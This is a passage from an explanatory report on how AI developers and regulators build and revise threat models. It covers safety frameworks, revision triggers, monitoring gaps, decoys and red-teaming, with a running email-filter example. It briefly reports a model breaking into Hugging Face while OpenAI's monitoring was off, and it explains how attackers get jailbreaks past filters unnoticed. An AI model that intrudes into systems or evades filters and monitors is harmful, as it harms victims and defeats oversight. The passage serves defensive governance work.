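Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy names the strongest attackers mostly in recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current policy leaves risks outside its scope, including most cyberattacks, to other documents such as the company's usage policy.

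Some of the exclusions rest on assumptions about how many people would benefit from a theft. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it then applied to its most capable models. It argued that few employees could steal a model, while a universal jailbreak could give many users unguarded access. Google argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. Both arguments are weaker if the thief publishes or sells the weights, because one capable thief can then supply people who could not steal them.

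For models that greatly help with cyberattacks, Google recommends security against well-resourced criminals, but not against leading states. It accepts that states might want such a model, but argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the harm, so stronger security isn't worth the loss of innovation. The assumption that the harm would be limited is clear enough to record with a date and check. The NCSC thinks AI will help attackers more in the short term, which is a reason to check the assumption soon.

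Google comes closest to planning for growth. It sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may become dangerous before the next full assessment, and it may adjust them if progress speeds up. Anthropic once had a similar margin, a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one. It dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation couldn't support confident predictions about how large the buffer should be.

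These mechanisms mostly respond to changes in the model. If a model stayed the same while the number of people attacking it grew 20-fold in a year, Anthropic's policy would not require an extra assessment because of that growth alone. The next scheduled report could be six months away, and by then the number of attackers would have grown about 4.5-fold.

Outside critics have focused on how much the companies judge themselves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the 2025 version doesn't say how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher security level but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement and has limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic requires a full outside review only when a report both covers models above its threshold for automating AI research and leaves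 out important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can ask for one at other times.

### What the law requires and what companies have promised

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance, but developers that don't sign it must show it another way.

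Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories agree to name the threat actors, including insiders, that their security measures should withstand. In doing so, they have to consider their models' current and expected capabilities. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. Those conditions could trigger revisions to the threat model, but OpenAI's framework doesn't list them.

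California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is binding too. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, review it at least once a year and explain what would make them update it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. But the law doesn't specify which attackers developers must consider, so a developer with a weak threat model can still comply.

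The definition of catastrophe also leaves out harm that grows with the number of attackers. OpenAI's framework, which it wrote partly to comply with SB 53, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If 20,000 criminals each used an assistant for a separate $50,000 fraud, the losses would total $1 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

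Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments concern teams, auditors and controls, so whether they improve threat models will depend on what the auditors ask to see.

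The email company is far too small for most of these duties, but it can use the documents they produce. If its supplier publishes a framework, the company can see which attackers the supplier considered and test its own product against the others.

### Revision triggers and calendar reviews

A revision trigger is an observation, chosen in advance and with a stated threshold, that requires a developer to reassess its threat model immediately. Triggers allow a faster response than reviews held on fixed dates, but only to changes that somebody thought to measure, so developers also need the scheduled reviews to give people a chance to notice other changes.

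Frequent reviews can make testing less thorough. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and the company later reported that this pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024. A developer with good triggers can leave more time between reviews because it doesn't have to wait for the next one to react to a sudden change.

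| Observation | Example of a threshold | Source of the data | Assumption to reassess |
|---|---|---|---|
| User growth | Twice as many users as at the last review | Account records | Number of attackers |
| A new attack tool | It gets more than one in 18,000 test messages past the filter | Public releases, followed by the company's own test | Success rate |
| A better open-weight model | It matches the closed model that wrote the company's test attacks | Published evaluations | Attackers' skill |
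| A change in attack traffic | Blocked messages rise or fall by half within a week | Filter logs | Attempts per attacker, and what the filter misses |

A fall in blocked messages belongs in the last row because it can be bad news. Attackers may have given up, or they may have found a method the filter doesn't recognise.

A threshold has to leave enough time to act. If attackers increase in proportion to users, the email company would go from 200 attackers to 400 when its users double. With a two-day response, its requirements would fail at about 224 attackers, so the first trigger in the table would come too late. The requirements would still hold at 400 if the company responded within one day.

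The company can calculate a better threshold from the rate of growth. If the number of attackers doubles every d months and the company needs k months to strengthen its defences, it should act when the number reaches

limit ÷ 2^(k/d)

If the number of attackers grows twentyfold in a year, it doubles about every 2.8 months. If the company's limit is 560 attackers and it needs a month to prepare, it should start preparing when there are about 440.

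Triggers can also be too sensitive. If a company has 20 of them, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, there will be at least one false alarm in 64% of months. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The first response should therefore be small, such as a day's investigation by one engineer, with stronger measures if the engineer confirms the change.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities has already worked as a trigger. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company concluded within days of testing Astra that the model might have reached that threshold. The Hugging Face break-in also led OpenAI to revise its safety practices, but only after another company had been attacked.

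A trigger can lead to a much more drastic response than a new filter. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A developer is less likely to improvise under commercial pressure if it has decided beforehand what would justify such a pause and what would end it.

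### Monitoring data and shared intelligence

No single data source can cover all these triggers. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, notices from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Outside sources matter because a customer may notice stolen money, or a journalist may see a jailbreak for sale, before the company does.

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods that helps others prepare. Developers publish some of it in misuse reports and exchange some privately. Anthropic (2026), in plans first published in October 2024, said it was developing a rapid process for sharing threat intelligence with partners. Google uses information from industry forums when it reviews its framework, and OpenAI consults the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

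Companies can't easily combine their counts if they classify attacks differently. In September, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. If they agree on one, "three severe jailbreaks this month" could mean the same thing at every company.

Details of a working jailbreak are risky to share because a leak would help attackers target any company that is still vulnerable. Much of the information useful for a threat model is safer to share, such as when the attack first appeared, how often it succeeds, what it costs and how someone detected it. The email company could use these facts to revise its forecasts without learning how the attack works. The information also has to arrive quickly. If one person knows a method and that number doubles daily, 128 people may know it by the time a warning arrives a week later.

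### When every reading looks normal

Suppose five people buy a method that gets half their messages past the email company's filter, and each sends two messages a day. At one stolen file for every 80 messages sent, they would steal about 46 files a year, more than four times what the company has decided to accept.

None of the triggers in the table would detect these attacks. The number of users hasn't doubled, nobody has published a tool, and the attackers may not need a better model. The filter logs look normal because the filter doesn't recognise the messages. The attacks produce only two or three approval requests a day among five million customers. The victims have no reason to complain because they still have their files.

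Missing data can look equally reassuring. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. As a result, OpenAI lacked monitoring data that could have corrected the underestimate. A developer can reduce this risk by monitoring a random sample of the systems classed as safe under its threat model.

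The email company could estimate how many attacks its monitoring misses by having somebody send harmless imitations to decoy mailboxes, without telling the staff who watch for attacks. If the staff detect 40 out of 50, their estimated detection rate for similar real attacks is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 90%. If they found 80 real attacks in the same period, the total was probably between 89 and 121. The estimate applies only to attacks that resemble the planted ones, so outsiders should write some of the test attacks.

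Decoys can also help detect theft, which otherwise leaves few visible signs. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included fake model weights. No honest employee should need to open them, so any attempt to do so is a warning. A company that assumes no outsider can reach the real weights can use decoys to help test that assumption, although they will not reveal a thief who goes straight to the real weights.

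Bounties give people who discover an attack a reason to report it. Hale (2026), in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, reported in November that OpenAI was raising its rewards for security researchers. But if a bounty programme produces no reports, the company can't tell whether its product is secure or nobody tried to attack it, so it should record how many people took part and how long they spent.

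Automated testers can work continuously. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* sets out a goal to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks for the company's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties it had run on its biological filters between April and September. A developer that reaches this standard should still keep outside testers, because an automated system may miss the same attacks as the filters it tests.

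OpenAI is combining the two approaches. On 2 November, it announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would test OpenAI's defences using OpenAI's own models. The researchers bring different expertise, but they could still miss whatever those models tend to overlook, so it would help to have another team use a competitor's model.

The results of all these tests should be among the triggers for reassessing the threat model. If the email company plants ten attacks a month and its staff miss more than three, it should reassess even if every other reading is normal. It should also reassess if an outsider reports a working attack method that its own monitoring did not detect, and search its old logs for earlier uses of that method.
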